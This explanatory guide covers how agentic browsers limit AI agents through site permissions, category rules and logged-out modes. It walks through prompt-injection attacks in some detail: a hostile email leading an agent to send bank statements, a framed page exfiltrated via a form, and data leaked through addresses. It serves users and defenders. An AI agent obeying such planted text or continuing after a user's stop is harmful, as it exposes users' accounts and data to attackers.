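# Site allowlists, blocked site categories and logged-out modes in agentic browsers

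## What the controls restrict and why they exist

An agentic browser is a browser, a browser extension or a remote browser in which an AI model navigates, clicks and types to carry out a task the user describes in ordinary words. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes one called Comet. Anthropic offers its Claude model as an extension, Claude in Chrome, and Google is adding a feature called auto browse to Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 but has since deprecated it. OpenAI now also gives ChatGPT a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. People use these products to compare prices, book tables, fill in forms and answer email, and much of that work happens in accounts they are already signed in to.

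Vendors limit the agent with three kinds of control. Site permissions determine which websites it may use. Category rules block whole classes of site, such as adult content, or make the agent ask before opening them, as with banks. Logged-out modes start the agent without the user's existing logins. All three limit the accounts and data the agent could reach and the actions it could take if it made a mistake or followed an instruction that somebody else had planted.

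### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser agent runs in a loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the steps: software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions (go to an address, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The cycle repeats with the resulting page until the task ends. The user gives the task once, at the start, and most of what the model reads after that comes from web pages.

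*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes agents that parse the page's underlying structure, agents that look at annotated screenshots, and hybrids of the two. Raw page code is bulky. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, shows a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page for screen readers, which reduces the same field to two short entries with reference numbers. The model can then reply with an instruction to type text into element 39. Screenshots preserve the layout that this text loses, but models can miss small targets in them. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it sometimes took several minutes to pick a date in a calendar widget.

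Some websites now also supply tools that an agent can call directly, for instance to update a shopping cart. These tools use the signed-in session too, and according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, they may offer functions that the visible page lacks.

The agent takes in more information than the task needs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agentic browser keeps a history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses, so data from one site can remain available after the agent moves to another. For example, an account number from a utility bill may still be in that history when the agent opens a public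 forum.

### Why a website cannot easily tell the agent from the user

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters tied to that user. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with later requests, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. This is called a signed-in session. An agent working in the same browser inherits the session, so its requests carry the same valid cookie as requests from the user's own clicks.

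The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, wrote in a court brief supporting Perplexity that only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with the website. The Comet assistant works on the page the browser has already loaded, and Perplexity's servers choose the next action without contacting the site.

Other clues reveal little. Many agents run in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so the "user-agent string" that identifies the browser looks generic. If the agent runs on the user's own machine, its traffic comes from an ordinary home connection. *FP-Agent*, a study by Wang and colleagues, sent seven agents to a specially built website. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web-security company, caught one of them. The researchers' own classifier caught all seven, mostly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some pasted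 text in one go, or jumped to a button without any mouse movement. Detection is therefore possible, at least until developers make their agents behave more like people, which the researchers expect may happen.

Amazon sued Perplexity over this problem in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not distinguish its activity from a human's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on August 4, 2026. The court reasoned that under the federal anti-hacking statute, the user is the person who "accesses"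 Amazon's computers and the assistant is a tool, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the judges confined it to that statute and the facts before them. On this narrow point, the court attributed the assistant's actions to the user, as a website does when it receives the user's login cookie. Anthropic and Google also tell users that they are responsible for what the agent does.

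Websites can block a remote browser more easily than one on the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns that a website may block the cloud browser even when it works normally in the user's own browser. But a website may not notice when an agent on the user's machine is clicking instead of the user, so the restrictions have to come from the browser, the vendor or the user.

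### One prompt injection in four steps

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or document that an AI agent may mistake for the user's instruction and follow. The agent has to read pages, emails and documents to do its job, so Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls a model that reads untrusted pages "inherently vulnerable".

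OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a busy user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight. It breaks down like this:

1. **The agent meets hostile text.** One of the emails comes from an attacker, who has written it to mislead the model.
2. **The agent follows it.** The model treats the attacker's text as part of the job and sets out to find bank statements.
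3. **The agent reaches an account or data.** The user has given it access to the mailbox, so it can search there for the statements.
4. **The agent does harm or sends data out.** It shares the statements with the attacker.

The attacker didn't need a password. Hossen calls the agent a "confused deputy", a term from an older case in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let users name the output file. A user who entered the billing file's name got the compiler to overwrite it, because the compiler didn't check whether its permission was meant to cover that user's request. In an attack on a browser agent, a hostile page chooses the target, and the agent acts on it with the permissions of the user's session.

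Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host (such as mail.example.com) and port number. The policy stops a malicious site in one tab from reading the bank account open in the next, but an agent can carry the data across instead. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attacker's page that embeds a frame from a sensitive site that permits framing. When the user asks for a summary of the page, injected text instructs the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form, which submits itself to the attacker. The policy does not prevent this because no script reads across origins. If an agent has this kind of access, the policy's protection depends on how well the agent resists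 prompt injection.

An agent that is allowed to open any web page can, in effect, also send data out, even without submitting a form or sending an email. The address it opens can contain private information, and the site's server receives that address. Parker reports that Chrome therefore restricts addresses composed by the model to known, public ones.

### Where each control acts

Site permissions, category rules and logged-out modes limit what an agent can encounter before an attack and what it can reach afterwards. They do not stop the model from following instructions in hostile text once it has read them. Vendors try to prevent that with training and with classifiers that scan incoming pages or proposed actions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards will not stop every attack, and the three controls exist for the attacks that get through.

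A site list helps limit both what an agent reads and where hostile text can send it. An agent that cannot open unfamiliar websites will not read what is on them, and a malicious product page cannot send an agent to the user's webmail if the agent has no access to it. The first protection is weaker. Parker names user reviews and embedded third-party frames among the places where injections appear, and both are common on reputable sites. In the email example, the hostile message, the bank statements and the means of sending them are all in one mailbox, so a user who allows the agent to use that site allows everything the attack requires. Lists are far more effective against attacks that need the agent to move from one site to another.

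Category rules make some of the most valuable targets harder to reach. Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites and asks the user before the agent opens one that deals with information such as banking transactions or medical records. Claude in Chrome asks before it opens financial sites and refuses adult and pirated content. The refusals probably serve a different purpose from the questions, since a piracy site is more likely to expose the agent to hostile content than to give it access to the user's money. A category rule also covers only sites in that category, and copies of the data exist elsewhere. In OpenAI's example, the statements were in the mailbox, so a rule about bank websites would not have applied.

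Logged-out modes limit what the agent can reach. Without the user's cookies, the agent in the example cannot open the mailbox, so the statements cannot be stolen, but it also cannot answer the email, which was its task. OpenAI recommends the mode for work that needs no login, such as vacation research, where losing access to accounts matters little. The agent can still read hostile text and follow it. In another of OpenAI's examples, an injection in an apartment listing gets the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of what the user asked for, and the attack does not require access to an account. Private information that the user typed into the request can also leak.

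The same controls limit ordinary mistakes. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may click the wrong button, add the wrong quantity to a cart or complete a purchase without permission. An agent with no access to the shop's account is much less able to make these mistakes. The same-origin study by Wang and colleagues also describes leaks that happen without an attacker, when an agent summarizes everything it can see and writes another site's data into the page.

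### Visiting, reading, acting and signing in

Allowing a site can let the agent load its pages and pass their contents to the model. It can also let the agent click, type and submit on the site, or sign in to a user's account. Products bundle these permissions differently, and a user who has agreed to one has sometimes agreed to the others.

A switch in Atlas's address bar controlled only whether ChatGPT could view the page the user was looking at. Google's design for Chrome has one group of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type, although Parker says the first version tracked only the second group. In Claude in Chrome, the choice "Always allow actions on this site" lets the agent work across a website without asking each time. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent must still ask before it downloads a file, enters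 potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

The controls on signing in cause the most confusion. Chrome asks the user before its auto browse agent uses Google's password manager to log in to a site, and the model never receives the password. Refusing permission prevents these new logins, but the agent can still access sites where the user is already signed in. ChatGPT's cloud browser, by contrast, starts with none of the user's sessions and requires separate approvals for accessing a website, signing in and taking consequential actions such as payments. Once the user has signed in, however, the login remains for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

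A person setting up one of these products first chooses which sessions the agent gets, because an account it cannot enter needs few further rules. They then choose which sites it can use and whether each permission lasts for one action or until they revoke it. Next they consider the vendor's category rules and what those rules don't cover, such as a mailbox full of bank statements. In a workplace, the user may not control the site lists. In Claude in Chrome, for example, an administrator's blocklist overrides the permissions an employee has given. Finally, the user checks which permissions are still in force and which accounts the agent's browser is signed in to.

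## Running the agent without the user's signed-in sessions

The accounts an agent can enter depend mostly on the browser it runs in. In the user's everyday browser, it has every login stored there, including ones the user has forgotten. In a browser with its own cookies, it starts with no logins and gains access to an account only when somebody signs in. This separate browser may be a second profile on the user's computer, a browser built into a desktop app, or a browser on a remote machine that the vendor runs.

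A separate-session browser starts logged out, but once the user signs in to a shop or an insurer, it usually stays signed in, and the agent starts its next task with access to that account. During 2026 OpenAI replaced a logged-out mode with browsers that work like this, so users who want a logged-out agent now have to keep it logged out themselves.

### Logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas

When OpenAI launched Atlas on October 21, 2025, users could run its agent logged in or logged out. A logged-in agent had access to the sites where the user already had a session. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, a logged-out agent used no pre-existing cookies and would not be logged in to any online account without the user's specific approval.

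Under the approval clause, the agent started logged out, but a user could allow a sign-in partway through a task, which gave the agent access to that account. At launch, OpenAI barred agent mode from using saved passwords and autofill data, so the agent had no easy way to log in by itself.

Atlas also had an incognito window, which OpenAI described as a way to log out of ChatGPT temporarily so that chats and browsing were not linked to the user's ChatGPT account. A user who wanted to keep the agent out of their bank account needed logged-out mode instead.

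Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes Atlas's agent-mode warning that attackers might get past the safeguards and reach the user's data, or act as the user on logged-in sites. OpenAI's help page offered logged-out mode as a way to reduce both risks.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted fuller advice the day after the launch, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for tasks that required no action in the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode suited "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and act on them as needed.

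Keeping the task narrow is probably the more useful part of that advice. Odd behavior is easier to notice when an agent is only supposed to fill a grocery cart, whereas almost any action might look like part of an open-ended request about email. Trust in the site is a weaker guide because reputable sites also carry text written by strangers.

Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he already worked that way, letting coding agents drive a browser that had none of his logins. He was much less happy with logged-in mode because it left a security decision to users, which he thought was unfair to almost all of them. Zenity Labs, a security research group, made the same complaint and added that signing in gives attackers more ways to reach the agent, since every email, calendar invitation and social media post it reads could contain hostile text. Logging out therefore also removes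 some of the routes for prompt injection.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that Atlas would stop working on August 9. The company directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and its Chrome extension, where they choose between browsers instead of switching on a mode.

The release notes told Atlas users that they could export their cookies and passwords to the desktop app. However, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas would provide export options where available, but that users could not import cookies and active sessions into another browser. If an export did work, the new browser may have started with old logins in it, so former Atlas users can't assume that it is logged out without checking.

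### A cloud browser that learned to stay signed in

OpenAI launched its cloud browser, a remote browser for its ChatGPT Work agent, in July 2026 and limited it to public pages, a stricter rule than Atlas's. The browser did not accept credentials, use autofill or a password manager, sign in to websites or make payments. If a website required one of those steps, the task stopped, and the user could not approve an exception. The browser could save cookies, but they did not let it sign in to anything.

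That changed on August 25, when OpenAI added sign-in for subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans. The agent now pauses when it reaches a supported login page and presents a secure form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the website's address and a preview of the form before entering a username, a password and, if required, a two-factor code. OpenAI says that these go directly to the remote browser, where the model cannot see them, and that ChatGPT does not store them.

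This protects the password, but the session stays active after the task ends. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that the stored cookie is the bigger concern, because it is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The argument holds for prompt injection, since the agent is already inside the account.

The session also carries over between devices. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a test the day after the release. The reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, where some sites blocked the login and the takeover screen froze. It worked better on an iPhone. One simple site accepted his credentials through the form, and Apple's affiliate dashboard let him in after he took over and solved several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to screen out automated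 visitors. He could then use both accounts from the Mac, because both devices controlled the same remote browser.

Frequent logins are a nuisance, which helps explain why vendors store them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added a similar feature for businesses in February 2026. According to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026), a customer can log in to a website once, save the cookies and local storage to a profile, and start later sessions already signed in. AWS says this cuts setup from minutes to tens of seconds for companies that run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. Those companies gain a lot from this, but a person who checks one insurance claim gains very little and still leaves a stored session behind.

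### The desktop app's own browser and the user's Chrome

The ChatGPT desktop app offers both arrangements. Its built-in browser keeps its own state and does not use the user's Chrome profile. The user can sign in to websites there, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists a control in the app's Settings menu for clearing cookies and logged-in status. The Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions.

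Users can choose a browser for each task. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that typing @ in a chat lists plugins, including Browser for the built-in browser and Chrome for the user's everyday one. Choosing between them is the most important privacy decision of the task. If the user doesn't choose, ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the extension could use an existing login. This is convenient, but it moves the agent from a browser signed in to perhaps one account to one signed in to all of them.

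OpenAI recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the Chrome extension only for sites that need the user's login, such as Gmail, Salesforce or internal company tools (*Codex Chrome extension*). The extension may also ask Chrome for permission to read the browsing history from all of the user's signed-in devices. ChatGPT asks before it uses that history for a task, and the user can't allow it permanently.

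The extension works only in the Chrome profile where it is installed, so a user can easily keep the agent out of their signed-in sessions by creating a new profile, installing the extension there and signing in only to accounts the agent may use. It's best to leave Chrome's sync off in that profile, since it could bring in the history the user wanted to keep out. Anthropic also advises using a separate browser profile for Claude. When more than one browser is connected to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to pick one, and picking the wrong one would undo the separation.

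### Gemini may change browsers during a task

Google's auto browse runs in the user's local Chrome and can access every site the user is signed in to. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, may work in the local browser or in a remote one. Google describes the remote browser as a new instance, not a copy of the user's own.

Spark can lose access to the user's signed-in sessions partway through a task. Local browsing needs the computer to be awake with Chrome running, so if the user shuts the laptop before the task is finished, Spark might continue in the remote browser, which doesn't have those sessions. If a website then asks for a login, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in.

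If the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini tries to find a way to continue the task, which may involve the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box. Browsing data may also be stored in both Chrome and the remote browser, and clearing cookies in Chrome doesn't delete the remote browser's data.

### Isolated profiles in Brave, shared sessions in Comet and Neon

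The security firm Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and traced their problems to a lack of isolation. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) recommends that developers run the agent's tools in a separate browser instance or in a minimal, sandboxed engine. The agent then cannot reuse or set the user's cookies, read or write their history, or open their local storage. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience people want from these products. Developers can restore some of it by having the user log in again inside the agent's browser, though this adds friction.

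When a user turns on AI browsing in Brave, a privacy-focused browser, it creates a new profile whose cookies, caches and logins do not cross into the regular one. Brave reasons that many people are logged in to their bank or email in their main profile, and that isolation limits the harm if the other defenses fail. As of May 2026, the feature was available in all of Brave's release channels, but only to users who switched on an experimental flag.

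Brave keeps the agent's profile and its data after the user closes the AI browsing window, and lists the profile among the user's ordinary browser profiles. A user who signs in to a shop there can expect the agent to be signed in next time too. Playwright, a tool that developers use to let agents control a browser, also keeps its profile by default. Playwright's *Profile & State* describes a separate profile for each project that keeps cookies and login state between sessions. A setup like Willison's therefore stays logged out only until someone signs in to a site.

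Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, works inside the user's browser session. HUMAN Security's *Perplexity Comet* lists cookies, logins, extensions and stored credentials among the things the assistant can use. HUMAN sells tools for detecting such agents, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the United Nations University also describes Comet as having access to all browser cookies.

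Perplexity has added controls to Comet since its launch. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, describes safeguards around actions such as logging in and buying. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports on a panel where users can block tasks on particular sites or turn off the assistant's web actions. These controls restrict what the assistant does with the user's signed-in sessions, but they don't give it a browser without those sessions.

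Opera has argued that letting the agent use the user's signed-in sessions is the private option. When it presented its Neon browser, Opera (2025) contrasted local browsing with agents that rely on "cloud-based virtual machines with your credentials", and said that history, logins and cookies stay on the user's computer. Opera later promoted Neon Do, the browser's agent, as working where the user is already logged in, so the user doesn't need to share passwords with a cloud service.

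A user of ChatGPT's cloud browser has to trust OpenAI with live sessions on a machine they cannot see, while a Neon user does not. But who holds the cookies is a separate question from what the agent can do with them. A hijacked agent in Neon acts from the user's own computer and could try every account open there, while one in a freshly cleared cloud browser has no accounts to try. For prompt injection, the number of open accounts matters more than the location of the machine. Outside agents can also use Neon. According to Opera's *Neon, for you and your agents*, the free plan includes a connector that lets users plug Claude or ChatGPT into the browser. Before doing so, they should check which logins the outside agent would get.

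When the agent uses the user's own session, logging out of a site also logs the user out of it in the same browser.

| Browser or mode | Whose cookies | Can it be signed in? | How long the login lasts | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, logged-out mode (retired August 9, 2026) | None at the start | With the user's specific approval | OpenAI gave no period | No longer applies |
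| ChatGPT cloud browser | Its own, on a remote computer | Yes, through a secure form | Until it expires or the user clears it | Settings > Cloud browser > Browser data > Cookies, for one site or all |
| ChatGPT desktop app, built-in browser | Its own, inside the app | Yes, in the browser | Until it expires or the user clears it | Desktop app Settings |
| ChatGPT browser extension | The user's | Already is | As long as the user's own session | Log out of the site, or clear its cookies, in that browser profile |
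| Gemini auto browse in local Chrome | The user's | Already is; can also log in through Google Password Manager with permission | As long as the user's own session | Log out of the site, or clear its cookies, in Chrome |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser | Its own | Only if the user takes over | Google gives no period | Separately from Chrome's data |
| Brave AI browsing | Its own, in an isolated profile | Yes, if the user logs in there | Survives closing the window | Brave Settings > profile management: clear the data or remove the profile |
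| Perplexity Comet | The user's | Already is | As long as the user's own session | Log out of the site, or clear its cookies, in Comet |
| Opera Neon Do | The user's | Already is | As long as the user's own session | Log out of the site, or clear its cookies, in Neon |

Since August 31, 2026, OpenAI has supported its ChatGPT extension in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi as well as Chrome. A Brave user could therefore run Brave's agent in an isolated profile and ChatGPT's agent in the profile with all their logins.

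### Signing in to one site and clearing it afterwards

The safest routine is to start logged out, sign in only to the site the task needs and remove that login at the end. In ChatGPT's cloud browser it goes like this:

1. **Look for leftovers.** Open Settings, then Cloud browser, and under Browser data select Cookies. Clear the data for all sites, or at least for every account this task doesn't need.
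2. **Do the public part first.** Let the agent search, read and compare while it has no accounts. This is when it is most likely to open unfamiliar pages.
3. **Start a new conversation for the signed-in part.** Hostile text from the first part may still be in the old conversation's history. Name the one website and the result you want, and copy over only the facts the agent needs.
4. **Sign in through the form.** Check the website's address and the preview first. Passwords and security codes should never go into the chat.
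5. **Clear that site's data when the task is done.** This signs the cloud browser out, and the agent will have to ask for a login next time.

Some services, including Google, list active sessions in their security settings and let the account holder end one there, so Notebookcheck's claim that users cannot sign the agent out from the website itself is too broad. This is a useful check if the user suspects that something went wrong, because it does not rely on the agent's vendor to delete anything.

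In the ChatGPT desktop app, users can do the equivalent by calling @Browser, declining any suggestion to use Chrome, and clearing the cookies in Settings afterwards. Brave users can clear the AI profile's data or remove the profile. In Comet or Neon, where the agent shares the user's session, the closest substitute is to log out of sensitive sites before starting or to keep those accounts in a different browser, which is much easier to stick to.

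Someone who clears a login after every task has to sign in again for the next one, and logging in is the weakest part of these products. The MacStories reviewer spent most of his effort getting past login screens. Leaving the session in place may be sensible for an account the agent uses daily, such as a website's visitor statistics. Clearing the login is worth the extra minute for an account that could move money or reset other passwords, as a main email account often can.

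### Tasks that stop at the login page

OpenAI's examples for its cloud browser, before and after it could sign in to sites, give a good idea of what users lose by running an agent logged out. In July, when the browser could open only public pages, OpenAI suggested checking restaurant availability, finding an item in stock nearby, finding flights, comparing products and asking businesses for quotes through public forms. Once the browser could sign in, OpenAI added booking an appointment at the motor vehicle office, signing up for a utility plan and checking the cost of X-rays and blood tests through an insurer's portal. Its current help page also lists reconciling invoices in accounting software.

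A logged-out agent can do most of some tasks but not the last step. It can search apartment listings but may be unable to save them to the user's account, and it can find a flight but leave the purchase to the user. The July version was designed to hand the page back at such a step so the user could finish. This takes the user a few minutes and lets them see the price before any payment.

Other tasks can only be done inside an account, such as answering email, handling invoices in accounting software or checking a patient's costs in an insurer's portal. An agent can't start these without a login, so the user has to either grant it a session or do the work by hand.

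An agent can also get stuck on a public page. OpenAI warned in July that a CAPTCHA or a block on automated visitors might end a task. Signing in doesn't remove either obstacle, so giving the agent access to the user's accounts is unlikely to be the right fix when it fails on a page that anyone can read.

### What a logged-out agent can still expose

Without the user's cookies, an agent can still leak what it knows from other sources, most obviously the user's request. Trail of Bits got agents to leak a user's name from the chat by opening a web address that contained it, which required no login. The firm notes that chat data is not always sensitive, and a name is of little value to an attacker, but a request for help with a medical bill might include a diagnosis, an insurer and a membership number.

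Memories can also give an agent personal information, such as the user's address, even when its browser has no cookies. ChatGPT can use relevant saved memories while it works in Chrome if the user has the Memories setting on. Brave isolates its agent's cookies, but the agent can still refer to the user's preferences and past research if the user enables memories. Google says Spark draws on chats, location and connected apps, among other things, and may share necessary information with third parties while acting for the user. ChatGPT has a project-only memory setting that keeps outside conversations out of a project, but ChatGPT Work does not run in projects with that setting.

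Connected apps probably matter most. These are services, such as Gmail or Google Calendar, that the user has linked directly to the assistant, and the link does not depend on the browser's cookies. A logged-out browser cannot open the user's webmail, but the agent may be able to read the same messages if the user has connected Gmail. In OpenAI's own package-tracking example, ChatGPT takes details from a connected email account and enters them on a public tracking page, so details from private email reach an outside website even though the browser is not logged in.

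ChatGPT chooses whether to use the browser, a connected app or both, and OpenAI advises users to prefer the connected app where it can do the job. Trail of Bits also recommends tools built for one service, because they offer an attacker fewer possibilities than a whole browser. But clearing cookies doesn't stop the agent from reaching an account through a connected app. A user who wants to keep it away from their mail also has to disconnect the mail app, or at least make ChatGPT ask before using it. The default setting for plugins is "Allow low-risk actions", which since September 2026 has also applied to new connections to health data. It lets ChatGPT use connected health information without asking each time, though sensitive actions such as emailing it to someone still need permission.

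A logged-out agent can also submit forms and post content. A public form for a plumber's quote may ask for a name, phone number and address, and the user can't take those details back once the agent submits them. A hijacked agent could post on forums and in comment sections that accept anonymous posts. Google says Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, and OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before actions that could be hard to reverse. Those requests help if the user reads the completed form before agreeing.

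Agents no longer always need a stored shop account to pay. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer. In November it gave them ChatGPT Wallet, according to the Filipino edition of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*. The user saves a card once, and the dot can then pay with a substitute card number that hides the real one from the agent and the seller. The user must approve the merchant, items and total for each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. This approval step, rather than the lack of shop logins, means an injection would have to get a bad purchase past the user.

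Finally, sessions the user adds later can persist into unrelated tasks. Suppose someone signs the cloud browser in to their electricity supplier on Monday to compare plans, then asks ChatGPT on Thursday to look through apartment listings. The second task needs no login, but the supplier's cookie is still in the browser. If a listing contains a prompt injection, the agent may be able to open the supplier's site as the customer, unless a site permission or the model's own defenses stop it. If the user had cleared the supplier's site data after Monday's task, the agent would have reached only a login page.

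## Granting access one site at a time

A leftover login does less harm if the agent needs the user's permission to open that site. In the electricity example, if the user had let ChatGPT use the supplier's site only for Monday's task, it would have to ask again on Thursday, and a request to open an electricity account would look odd in the middle of an apartment search. If the user had allowed the site permanently, ChatGPT would not ask.

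Products usually offer this permission, called a site grant, as a single button, but that button determines how much of the web the grant covers, how long it lasts, whether the agent may act or only read, and what it must still ask about.

### What one click on "Allow" covers

Most grants apply to a host, the name of the server in a web address. OpenAI bases its Chrome extension's prompts on the host, so permission for calendar.google.com should not extend to mail.google.com, even though the same Google login opens both. A grant for the whole domain, google.com, would cover the calendar, the mailbox, the user's documents and the account settings. OpenAI's documentation describes the prompts as host-based but calls the saved entries "domains", and it doesn't explain whether an entry for example.com also covers mail.example.com. A user can check by allowing one host and then asking for a page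 on another host in the same domain.

Chrome's own agent works with origins, which are slightly narrower than hosts because they also include the scheme and port. Claude in Chrome can request permission for a single action. Permission for a host covers the whole account, even though people tend to think in terms of single pages ("read this invoice"). On a shop's website, that permission includes the product pages, order history and saved addresses.

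In June 2026, OpenAI's extension let users allow a website for the current chat, always allow the host, or decline. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), a trade blog's guide to the extension's October update, lists the choices as allowing once, allowing a site or allowing all sites.

Access granted for "the current chat" has no fixed duration. Some people start a new chat for every question, while others keep one travel chat going for months, so their grants may last almost as long as permanent ones. Grants also accumulate within a chat. By the end of a long task, the agent may be able to move among ten hosts that the user approved one at a time and never considered together.

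Few products let a user allow reading but not acting on a particular site. Atlas's page-visibility switch controlled only reading, and every site was readable until the user turned visibility off. The current extension separates reading from acting by mode. According to Digital Matters, ChatGPT can read across the user's open tabs in Chat mode, for example to compare pricing pages. In Work mode, it can also fill in forms, send messages and download files.

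Google is exploring finer permissions than site-by-site access. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Google engineers intend to build a prototype that extends WebDriver BiDi, a protocol for automating browsers. An agent would start with few permissions and request particular pages or abilities. The user could let it visit a page to gather information but not click or type there, which would prevent it from logging in, submitting a form or buying anything. The user could also withdraw permission while the agent was working.

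The proposal would also make Chrome enforce the limits, which an agent's developer usually does today. When someone installs OpenAI's extension, Chrome may ask them to let it read and change their data on all websites. The narrower prompts for each website then come from OpenAI's own software. Under Google's proposal, Chrome would apply the restrictions even to an agent with no safeguards of its own. Google hasn't confirmed when, or whether, this will reach users. Permission to click would still be crude, because the browser might not be able to distinguish a button that opens the next page from one that deletes something.

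Vendors add confirmations for particular actions. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask before it shares personal information, makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. Before it sends sensitive information, it is supposed to explain what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Instructions on a website do not count as the user's approval. These rules work only if the software recognizes what an action will do. A button marked "Continue", for example, might lead to a second page of questions or place an order.

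### OpenAI's three settings and the exceptions to them

Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser choose a general rule under Settings > Cloud browser. OpenAI offers three:

- **Always ask**, the default, sends every request for a new website to the user.
- **Auto approve** has ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** opens every website to the agent, and OpenAI recommends against it.

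The user can also allow or block individual websites, and these choices override the general rule. Someone who keeps "Always ask" can turn off the prompts for a railway timetable site, and someone who prefers "Auto approve" can still block their bank's website.

"Auto approve" is appealing because the cloud browser is meant to work while the user is away. With "Always ask", a user may come back after an hour to find that ChatGPT stopped at the second website, waiting for an answer. But ChatGPT's check of each address, as OpenAI describes it, can catch only some problems, such as a phishing site with a strange name. The address of an ordinary review page doesn't show what strangers have written there, and the address of the user's own webmail looks safe. If a hostile review sends the agent to the mailbox, the address alone gives ChatGPT little reason to stop.

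A better compromise is to keep "Always ask", allow the few sites that cause most of the interruptions, and block the sites the agent should never need. The blocks are worth setting up even if ChatGPT would already ask about those sites, because they still apply if the user later switches to a looser general rule.

In the Chrome extension, the user manages an allowlist and a blocklist. If the user removes a site from either list, ChatGPT has to ask again before using it. The "always allow browser content" setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", turns off these requests for all sites.

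OpenAI's built-in desktop browser also asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed the host or picked a more permissive setting. OpenAI documents separate settings screens for the cloud browser, Chrome and the built-in browser, so it's safest to assume that a block in one does not carry over to the others.

ChatGPT can use a site on OpenAI's allowlist without asking again, and it can still use other sites if the user agrees. When an organization sets an allowlist for Claude, Claude can use only the sites on that list. An employee used to Claude's allowlist at work could easily mistakenly believe that approving five sites for ChatGPT at home limits it to those five.

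### Claude's three modes

Claude in Chrome combines site grants with a mode that determines how often the agent asks for approval. The modes are "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The extension's side panel currently has two versions, and manual approval works differently in each.

In the classic panel, Claude first turns the user's request into a plan that lists the websites it intends to use and its approach. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. Once the plan is approved, Claude can follow it without asking about each step, but it needs further permission for any website that isn't on the list. Of these products, this one probably asks for site decisions at the best time, because the user sees the listed sites together and before Claude has opened pages that might mislead it.

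The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and doesn't give the user a plan to approve. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny".

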